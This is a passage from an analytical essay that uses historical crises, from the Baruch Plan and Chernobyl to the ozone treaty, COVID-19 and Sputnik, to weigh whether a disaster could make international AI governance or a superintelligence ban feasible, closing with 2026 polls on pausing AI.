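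The American response to Hiroshima is among the clearest cases of a crisis moving the Overton window. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged international control of atomic weapons on Roosevelt in August 1944, but he achieved little, and the president wondered whether he was a security risk. A month later, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, recommended an international inspectorate. Within a year of Hiroshima, a stronger version of their proposal, the Baruch Plan, was the official policy of the United States, then the only country with the bomb. American press reaction was almost uniformly favourable, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Even the isolationist New York Daily News, which would have preferred an arms race, called it the best plan if there had to be one.

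But much of the support was shallow. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch and his team as cynical realists who wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromise. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had come to support cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. The same fear also made violent proposals respectable. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and so, for a time, did the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed bombing Soviet atomic plants if Moscow did not accept the Baruch Plan.

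### Six months of talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a plan that reversed Baruch's sequence. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have been the only country destroying weapons, because no other country had any.

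The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls what followed a debate "in name only", which is accurate on the main points, though the Soviet position did shift a little. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the shift through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his side appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway does not think this means Stalin wanted an agreement. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control.

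Time's *The Inflexibles*, from December 1946, describes growing displeasure among American allies as well, in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. It says that only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The commission nevertheless adopted his proposals at the end of the month by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It sent its report to the Security Council, which returned the question to the commission in March 1947. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and suspended its talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

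### Three explanations for the failure

One explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Historians still know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but the cables and private remarks support this explanation.

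A second explanation is that whichever side went first would have been exposed. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets would have revealed what they had while the United States kept making bombs, and the Americans could have walked away afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check Soviet factories. The United States had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb to protect western Europe.

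Inspection itself was dangerous, so better drafting would not have solved this. Inspectors thorough enough to find a hidden bomb factory would also know where to bomb it, but restricting them enough to keep targets secret could make them miss the factory. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to the Soviets like a threat to their existence.

The third explanation is that the American terms were at fault. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, argues that American planners worked out what an effective system would need but hardly considered what the Soviets could accept. They based the terms on the technology and assumed that the technical logic would persuade everyone. Baruch then made agreement depend on removing the veto, though the veto probably didn't matter. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if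 a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. American senators were no keener than Stalin to lose their own veto. Wu notes that in 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of force.

Overconfidence about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last made compromise seem unnecessary. Official American estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought they lacked good uranium and the industry to use what they had. In 1944, Bush and Conant had guessed three or four years, and the Soviets tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

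The American terms explain why the talks were so unproductive and why even friendly governments lost patience. But they don't explain the plan's failure well, since a more generous plan would still have needed Stalin's consent. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. They think only very different circumstances could have saved the plan, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

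The timing of Stalin's crash programme, which began soon after Hiroshima, is the most awkward fact for the crisis hypothesis. The bombing made international control official policy in Washington, but it also convinced the Soviet government, whose consent Washington needed, that it had to have the weapon. Hiroshima made the status quo worse for Stalin, but he could remedy that by building a bomb instead of signing a treaty. An AI disaster that also proved how powerful the technology was could similarly convince Beijing or Washington that it had to have it.

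### How far the comparison with AI goes

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that one large accident of history might have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how decision-makers formed and changed their beliefs, and putting less weight on the final outcome. They also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology, most of which make control harder. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments owned nearly everything nuclear in the 1940s. Everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the dangers of AI can seem theoretical or far-fetched. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack, extra weapons add little. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so a country that agrees to stop may be giving up more.

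Two of the differences are encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests conflict less completely. The first point has held up better than the second. Mutual knowledge matters for inspection because a country reveals less by admitting inspectors if its rival already knows where its large data centres are. But inspectors might still learn how the models work, which may be the secret a government most wants to keep.

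### A monopoly at home and a weaker agency abroad

Congress created a national nuclear monopoly while Baruch was failing to create an international one. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, the government owned all existing and future fissionable material in the country. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the core of the technology under this law as a government monopoly. Congress also revoked, with compensation, every patent on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, according to the text held by the US National Security Agency.

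This was an extraordinary law for a country so attached to private enterprise. But the government had paid for the bomb and already controlled the programme through the army, so it had no thriving private industry to expropriate, which makes the law a weaker precedent for a government takeover of AI laboratories. A wartime committee had also been drafting a bill, which reached Truman shortly after Japan surrendered. The fight that followed was about who would run the monopoly. Scientists thought the first version, the May-Johnson bill, gave the military too much power, and they campaigned for civilian control. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate passed a civilian version on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and a five-member commission took over from the army.

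Zaidi and Dafoe think the successful domestic campaign used up time and energy that scientists might have spent on the international plan, and led Republicans who sided with the military on domestic control to oppose international control. The full monopoly lasted eight years. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, explains that it became harder to defend after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, because there was less left to keep secret. Republicans in Congress had always wanted private nuclear power, and in 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence.

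The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was created later, without a disaster. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. It had no monopoly on mines or reactors and no power to stop anyone building a bomb, and membership did not require the Soviet Union or the United States to give up any weapons. The Soviet Union was sceptical at first, but joined because it hoped for political influence and scientific contacts and did not want the Americans to dominate peaceful nuclear power.

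Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for superintelligence, contrasts the "much weaker" IAEA with the agency Baruch proposed and suggests that partial enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The history supports that, but the weaker agency might not have been acceptable to either superpower in 1946. By 1957 both had large nuclear programmes, so they could accept an agency that left those alone. The IAEA's inspections under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 came later still. Today's proposals for an AI inspectorate mostly copy the IAEA, which took more than a decade to build.

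### From Cuba to Fukushima

| Shock | Already in place | Who had to agree | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945: international control | Memos from 1944; the new UN | US and Soviet Union above all | No agreement |
| Hiroshima, August 1945: American law | Army programme; a draft bill | Congress and Truman | State monopoly, August 1946 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Test-ban talks since 1958 | US and Soviet Union, plus Britain for the test ban | Hotline, June 1963; partial test ban, August 1963 |
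| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | A federal regulator; the IAEA | American nuclear companies | Industry inspection body, December 1979; no treaty |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | The IAEA, with both blocs as members | IAEA members, including the Soviet Union | Two conventions, September 1986 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | The IAEA and both conventions | IAEA members | Non-binding action plan, September 2011 |

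The missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war, and during it their leaders' messages sometimes took hours to arrive. The hotline removed that delay without requiring either side to give anything up. The test ban was harder because negotiators had been stuck for years on how many inspections the Soviets would allow to check for underground tests, much the same quarrel that Baruch and Gromyko had had. They reached a treaty in 1963 by leaving out underground tests and banning only those in the air, in space or under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

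The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, has compared historical warning shots and the agreements that followed them. It argues that these two modest measures laid the groundwork for the non-proliferation treaty and the first strategic arms agreement, in 1972. That is plausible but hard to show, because the French bomb test in 1960 and the Chinese test in 1964 would have given both superpowers a reason to want a non-proliferation treaty even without the Cuban missile crisis.

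At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a cooling failure and operator errors caused a partial meltdown. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before. President Carter's inquiry led to reforms at the federal regulator, and nuclear companies set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff inspected plants and compared their performance so that badly run companies would face pressure from the rest. Utilities, which were already ordering few new reactors, cancelled many planned ones.

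Foreign governments studied the reports and changed their own training and emergency plans. They had no reason to negotiate, since radiation had not harmed their citizens and the United States could fix its own regulator. The IAEA reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending expert teams to plants, but only when the host country asked.

The explosion at Chernobyl spread fallout across much of Europe. Moscow admitted to an accident only after workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the fallout two days later and Sweden applied pressure. No treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbours, a gap that diplomats could fill quickly. Five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted one convention requiring early notification and another on emergency assistance. The newsletter The Option Space gives much of the credit to the IAEA, which had lawyers, nuclear experts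 and the trust of both blocs. It notes that the law of the sea took nine years to negotiate and that even the landmine ban, a deliberately fast treaty, took 14 months. Those treaties demanded far more of their members, as the newsletter partly concedes, so the IAEA probably saved less time than the comparison implies.

Chatham House, the London think tank, cites Chernobyl in arguing that crises can weaken vetoes and make AI governance possible. But the Soviet government made only a small concession, promising to report accidents that might affect other countries. It agreed when it was embarrassed and had begun a policy of greater openness. The conventions it signed did not close any reactors or let foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. Asking Gorbachev to put Soviet reactors under international ownership would have been a much better test of whether crises weaken vetoes.

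Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led to no new convention. Much of the reason is probably that governments already had treaties on notification and assistance, which they had lacked before Chernobyl. The main remaining issue was the safety of the reactors themselves, which countries with large nuclear industries preferred to regulate at home. IAEA members settled for a non-binding action plan. Japan did make a major change in 2012, when it replaced its discredited regulator with a more independent one, but this required approval only from its own parliament.

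### Did the crises create anything new?

In most of these cases the crisis sped up something that people had already begun. Negotiators had spent four years on a test ban before the missile crisis. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on accident reporting and emergency assistance in the mid-1980s, before Chernobyl, so its staff had existing text to work from. The American government would have needed some law for its atomic programme after the war even if it had never used the bomb. We can only guess how much time each crisis saved. It may have been a year or two for the test ban, but it could have been much longer for the Chernobyl conventions, since governments had been content with voluntary guidelines and nothing else was pushing them to change.

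The Baruch Plan failed even though it also had authors and drafts ready, the public was frightened, and it received more public attention than any of the others. It required the Soviet Union to give up the most powerful weapon in the world while its main rival still had it. The superpowers signed the later agreements, none of which required anything close to that.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best candidate for an institution that a crisis caused. American nuclear companies created it within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, and after Chernobyl operators around the world copied it by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Each company had learned that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. They also had little to lose by sharing what they knew, because most American utilities then had a local monopoly and did not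 compete for customers. AI companies might learn the same lesson from a serious accident, but they do compete, and some would see a rival's accident as a chance to take its business.

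## Cases from ozone, finance, computer security, health and space

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in most refrigerators and spray cans, competed worldwide, unlike the American nuclear utilities. Yet the largest of them, DuPont, eventually supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty restricting CFCs. The protocol is the strictest agreement to come out of the five cases in this section. The other four cases are the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry computer attack, COVID-19 and Sputnik.

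### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had observed any damage, but American consumers reacted to the idea alone. Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in 1975, other companies followed, and the US government then banned most CFC aerosols. European governments mostly did not, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result.

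Concern about ozone loss faded in the early 1980s. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Diplomats kept working anyway, and in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs. They also asked the UN Environment Programme to prepare a protocol that would set limits, to be signed in 1987 if possible.

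Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. The 1987 target predated the news, so the hole does not explain why governments were negotiating a protocol, though it may explain why they agreed to a strong one.

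People who studied or took part in the talks disagree about whether the ozone hole helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, possibly with natural causes. He describes the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to events. Maxwell and Briscoe think the frightening image of a hole broke the political stalemate while scientists were still arguing about its cause. *Protecting the ozone* partly supports both views, since it says publicity about the hole added impetus but notes that the agreement took no account of the hole's chemistry. Benedick had told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, so he had good reason to keep the hole out of his arguments, although newspapers still covered it.

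DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported a worldwide limit. It said it still saw no immediate danger from current emissions but considered continued growth unwise. It estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if somebody provided the incentive. DuPont had no profitable substitutes ready, although people often attribute the treaty to such substitutes. It had identified some promising chemicals and then shelved them because customers would not pay more.

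Maxwell and Briscoe explain why a limit on CFCs appealed to DuPont. CFCs had become a poor business, with prices that had hardly risen in real terms for a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and they were hard enough to make that few rivals could follow. But it needed governments to create the market for them. DuPont also expected strict American regulation sooner or later, and a treaty would bind its European competitors as well.

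The Reagan administration nearly backed out. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led officials who questioned the science and opposed deep cuts. According to Benedick, opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) include a May 1987 analysis by the president's own economists, who had started out sceptical. They calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. On 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't "have the answers". Six days later he approved every option the State Department wanted. The Archive calls the days in between something of a mystery, though it gives much of the credit to George Shultz, the secretary of state.

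Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Proof came only in March 1988, when an international panel tied the Antarctic hole to CFCs and reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere. That month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, but the company reversed itself within three weeks. It still lacked some substitutes, and the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports the company's warning that architects might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

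The radical measure, a worldwide ban on a useful class of chemicals, came third, after a convention that set no limits and then a cut of half. This is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, with a scientific shock partway through that made the later measures much stricter.

The treaty has lasted, every country has ratified it, and scientists expect the hole to close by the 2070s. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes this year's large hole to unusual polar winds, and quotes a NASA veteran's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The treaty's weak point now is monitoring. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing as the observing network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global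 monitoring network shrinks* (2026). An AI treaty that depended on inspectors could likewise lose them long after governments had stopped worrying about the danger.

### The financial crisis of 2008

After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, credit froze across much of the world. Governments already had a forum in the G20, where finance ministers from the largest economies had met since 1999. In November 2008 the presidents and prime ministers of these countries met as the G20 for the first time. In April 2009 they turned the Financial Stability Forum, a small body also created in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate to watch for risks.

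The main new rules came from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that had set capital standards since 1988. Its Basel III agreement of 2010 raised the shareholders' money that banks must hold to absorb losses from 2 percent of their risk-weighted assets to 7 percent, including a buffer they may draw on in bad times. The new board took about seven months, and the new standard took a little over two years.

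Each country writes the standards into its own law, and neither the board nor the committee can compel a government to do so. Because there was no treaty for parliaments to ratify, countries could agree faster, but they could also retreat more easily. In 2018 the US Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which fell below the new threshold with about $209 billion, collapsed in 2023. American regulators then proposed to complete Basel III by raising capital requirements for the largest banks by about 16 percent. The banks campaigned hard against this, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a plan to raise them by about 9 percent instead. The European Union and Britain also postponed parts of the package. Banks still hold far more capital than in 2007, so this looks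 like Higgs's ratchet, in which part of an expansion is reversed and the rest is permanent.

A more radical idea, taxing financial transactions, failed. The economist James Tobin suggested a tax on currency trades in 1972, and campaigners promoted versions of it for years. The European Commission proposed a broader tax in 2011, when banks were about as unpopular as they have ever been. But EU tax law requires every member state to agree, and several refused. A smaller group of countries then tried to go ahead without them but could not agree on a design. The proposal had a drafted text and the Commission's support during a crisis, but single governments could still block it.

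Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) present the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a model for AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. They argue that the response worked because every major economy suffered alike, people understood the cause, institutions already existed, and emergency powers let a few officials act fast. The last two reasons are right, but the first two are overstated. China's economy grew by more than 9 percent in 2009, and the big banks in Canada and Australia did not fail. The official American inquiry split along party lines over the cause, and its 2011 report included two dissents. Wilkinson and colleagues do acknowledge one serious drawback, which is that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the rules that followed.

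### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which had to cancel appointments and operations. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates that it cost the health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. A lone security researcher stopped the spread that same evening by registering a web address that the software checked.

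Much was ready beforehand. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only in 2016, coordinated the response. Afterwards the British government centralised its handling of cyber emergencies and gave them more prominence in its emergency planning.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had made a radical international proposal before the attack. In February 2017 he called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would promise not to attack civilians' computers. He repeated the call within days of the attack, but no such treaty followed. In June a UN group of government experts on cyberspace ended its talks without agreement, and the same month another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw.

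Wilkinson and colleagues think WannaCry at least clarified which targets countries consider off limits, such as hospitals. But the UN norms they cite date from 2015, so the attack can at most have reinforced them. Governments had reasons not to go further. WannaCry used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the governments that would have had to sign a treaty were among the main users of such tools. The British and American governments formally blamed North Korea in December, when most people had already lost interest. A quick repair also removed much of the pressure to act. An AI accident that developers could fix with an update might be forgotten just as quickly.

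### COVID-19

Health officials were better prepared for COVID-19 than anyone in the cases above. The World Health Organization (WHO) was more than 70 years old, and after SARS, governments had revised its International Health Regulations, which oblige them to report dangerous outbreaks. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020. Governments then closed borders and adopted their own measures, from mostly voluntary advice in Sweden to mass quarantine in China. The official death toll is above 7 million, and estimates of the true toll range from about 19 million to 36 million.

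During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists cooperated well and had vaccines within a year, but governments cooperated badly. Rich countries bought up the early doses, which left COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines fairly, short of supplies. Although everyone had an interest in ending the pandemic, each government had a stronger interest in vaccinating its own voters first. The United States and China also blamed each other, partly because nobody could establish whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory.

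WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 emergency began. The United States had pulled out of the talks in January 2025, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO. The agreement is still not in force. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products companies develop from them. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

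The annex has reopened the dispute over vaccines. Developing countries want a guarantee that they will get some of the vaccines made from the virus samples and genetic sequences they share. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries favour anonymous access to the sequences, which would make any such guarantee impossible to enforce. Negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026 and failed again in July. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated 13 November, gives the new target as May 2027.

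The delay is a reason to doubt that a crisis will lead governments to settle the details later. They adopted the parts they could agree on and deferred deciding who gets what. Most designs for a joint AI project would raise that question from the start.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It did no damage, but it suggested that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads to American cities. Most Americans had not been greatly alarmed when they heard about the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, or about a long-range missile test that August. Few people agreed with the admiral who dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch".

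After Sputnik, the US government quickly founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the ancestor of today's DARPA, in February 1958. Congress passed the law creating NASA in July and the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science teaching and student loans, by September. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had also tripled from its level before Sputnik. Congress had given the foundation $3.5 million in its first full year, though in 1945 Vannevar Bush had proposed a first budget of $33.5 million for such a foundation.

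As with the ozone treaty, most of the ideas predated the crisis. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915, both superpowers had already announced plans for satellites, and Congress had been arguing about federal aid to schools for years. But NASA was a large new institution with its own mission, and it opened less than a year after Sputnik. By that standard, the episode supports the crisis hypothesis better than any other case here.

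Sputnik did nothing to restrain the space race. A treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit came only in 1967, after ten years of racing. The United States feared falling behind and could speed up on its own, but slowing down required Soviet consent. The proposed Manhattan Project for AI has the same advantage over any treaty, because one government could start it without a rival's agreement. A sudden Chinese lead would do more to build support for it, as Sputnik did for the space program, than an accident would.

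### Two lists of conditions

Several writers have tried to identify what separates shocks that lead to agreements from those that don't. The newsletter comparison that credited the IAEA with the speed of the Chernobyl conventions names five conditions: existing institutions, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, political alignment and available solutions. Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors: framing (whether people see an event as a shared danger or an isolated failure), authority that people accept as legitimate, existing pathways for turning decisions into action, and incentives. Pathways are much the same as institutions, and incentives much the same as political alignment, so the two lists together contain seven distinct conditions.

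Anyone who fills in such a list knowing that a treaty followed will tend to find that interests were aligned. To reduce this bias, the ratings in the table are based on what a well-informed official could have known six months after the shock, or at the time of the agreement if that came sooner. A condition scores 1 if it was present, ½ if it was partly present or in dispute, and 0 if it was absent. The result column covers only international agreements.

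| Shock | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Shared framing | Accepted authority | Total | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 5 | None |
| Sputnik, 1957 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2 | None for years |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Hotline and test ban in 10 months |
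| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 3 | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 2½ | Binding cuts in 28 months, later a ban |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 6 | New board, non-binding standards |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 3½ | Non-binding plan |
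| WannaCry, 2017 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4 | No treaty |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Agreement after 5 years, not in force |

Many of these scores are debatable, and another person could easily reach a total one point higher or lower. Even so, the lists fit the record on modest agreements reasonably well. Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis have the highest totals and produced quick results, while Sputnik and Three Mile Island are near the bottom and produced none.

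Feasibility checklists do badly on the two most radical proposals. In early 1946 the Baruch Plan's prospects looked decent, since the Soviet Union had just agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy and almost everyone accepted that the bomb was a common danger, but the plan failed. In late 1985 a strict ozone treaty looked hopeless, since nobody knew what had caused the ozone hole and both DuPont and the European Community still opposed limits, but countries agreed to one in 1987. Two cases cannot prove much, but a checklist that gets both wrong is a poor guide to whether a superintelligence treaty could pass.

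### Cases that break the conditions

Each condition has at least one case that doesn't fit it. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine ban outside the UN's disarmament conference, which had stalled, so an established forum is not essential and can even be an obstacle. They agreed to the ozone treaty without clear attribution. The Cuban missile crisis led to a test ban although neither superpower had fired a nuclear weapon, whereas WannaCry did harm in 100 countries and led to no treaty. An available solution is neither necessary nor sufficient, since the ozone targets were beyond the best technology of 1987, while a patch for WannaCry already existed and most of its victims hadn't installed it.

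The two conditions that only Wilkinson and colleagues list, framing as a global emergency and legitimate authority, do not fit the cases any better. Few events have been framed more strongly as a global emergency than COVID-19. Legitimate authority was weak in Washington in June 1987, when the cabinet was split over ozone and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, yet the United States kept its strong position.

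Political alignment is the hardest to refute, mainly because it is hard to define. If it means a shared interest in solving the problem, then COVID-19 is a counterexample, as Wilkinson and colleagues come close to saying when they note the clear mutual interest in controlling the disease. If it means that the governments that matter want the particular deal on offer, it is almost impossible to refute, but it amounts to little more than the claim that governments sign treaties when they want to. The useful definition lies somewhere in between and requires evidence from before the signing, such as a company's private profit forecasts or a ministry's estimate of costs. This evidence exists for ozone, and the cost estimate changed minds.

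Explanations based on institutions have a similar problem. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure on COVID-19 partly to a lack of institutional foundations, because WHO was weak and could not enforce anything. The newsletter draws the opposite lesson from the same facts, that WHO and its rules existed but were not enough. WHO had binding regulations in 2020, while the Financial Stability Forum had no legal powers in 2008. The forum probably counts as a strong foundation mostly because the response to the financial crisis went fairly well.

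The choice of cases makes matters worse. The newsletter picked well-known episodes that differed in how much cooperation followed. Wilkinson and colleagues picked theirs partly for contrasting responses, which is close to picking by outcome. Both are defensible ways to look for ideas, but with so few cases, chance alone will produce convincing patterns. Suppose a condition is as likely to be present as absent, whatever the outcome. In four cases, the number that the newsletter examines at length, it will match success and failure perfectly with probability

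(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

A writer who considers 20 plausible conditions should therefore expect 20/16, or 1.25, to fit every case by chance. With the three cases that Wilkinson and colleagues study in detail, the expected number is 2.5. With the ten cases in the table, it falls to about 0.02, so a condition that fitted all ten would deserve attention, but none of the seven conditions fits them all.

Wilkinson and colleagues also apply different standards of success to different crises. They treat WannaCry as productive because Britain reorganised its cyber defences, and COVID-19 as a failure because the world did not build a lasting international system. If national reform counts as success, COVID-19 was productive too, since many governments reformed their health agencies afterwards. This inconsistency weakens their advice. They conclude from the 2008 financial crisis that crises hitting all the major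 powers offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance, and from WannaCry that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad ones. Both could be true, but planners could then interpret almost any disaster as a promising opportunity.

A case from outside both lists is a fairer test of them. In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled oil onto British and French beaches. A UN shipping agency already existed, the cause was obvious and the harm crossed a border, although shipowners and coastal countries disagreed about who should pay. By November 1969 governments had adopted two conventions, one on liability and one letting countries act against dangerous wrecks on the high seas. The outcome fits both lists, but this was again a modest agreement that left the tanker business intact.

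Ozone is the only one of these cases in which governments banned something valuable. Unlike the others, it involved a dominant company, DuPont, that expected to make money from the ban. An AI developer with strong safety testing might similarly hope to profit from a licensing law that slower rivals struggled to meet. A ban on superintelligence would leave companies no obvious substitute to sell, unless they came to believe that narrower systems would earn them more.

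## Opinion polls on radical AI proposals

American consumers turned against CFC sprays before their government banned them. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence believe the public is again ahead of politicians. In September 2026, six pollsters asked Americans how fast AI should advance. The results look contradictory. One poll found 68 percent support for a pause and a permanent ban, while another found that very few people want to stop AI.

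### The September polls

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, came closest to testing support for the Sanders-Casar bill. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (72 percent), independents (70 percent) and Republicans (63 percent). The firm released the results on 9 September, about two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Respondents judged a short description, so the poll is weak evidence of how voters view the bill's more contentious details, such as the ban on possessing "precursor" systems.

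Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48 percent wanted to pause AI development, 31 percent wanted to continue, and 22 percent didn't know. People who voted Democratic in 2024 favoured a pause by 58 percent to 28. Trump's voters were almost evenly split, at 44 percent to 40.

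Public First put the same question to people in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that between 45.1 and 50.8 percent favoured a pause in each country. This is a narrow range, given that the United States has several of the leading AI companies and Spain has none. The similar levels of support are mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to build a coalition of democracies, but a treaty would also need China, which Public First did not poll.

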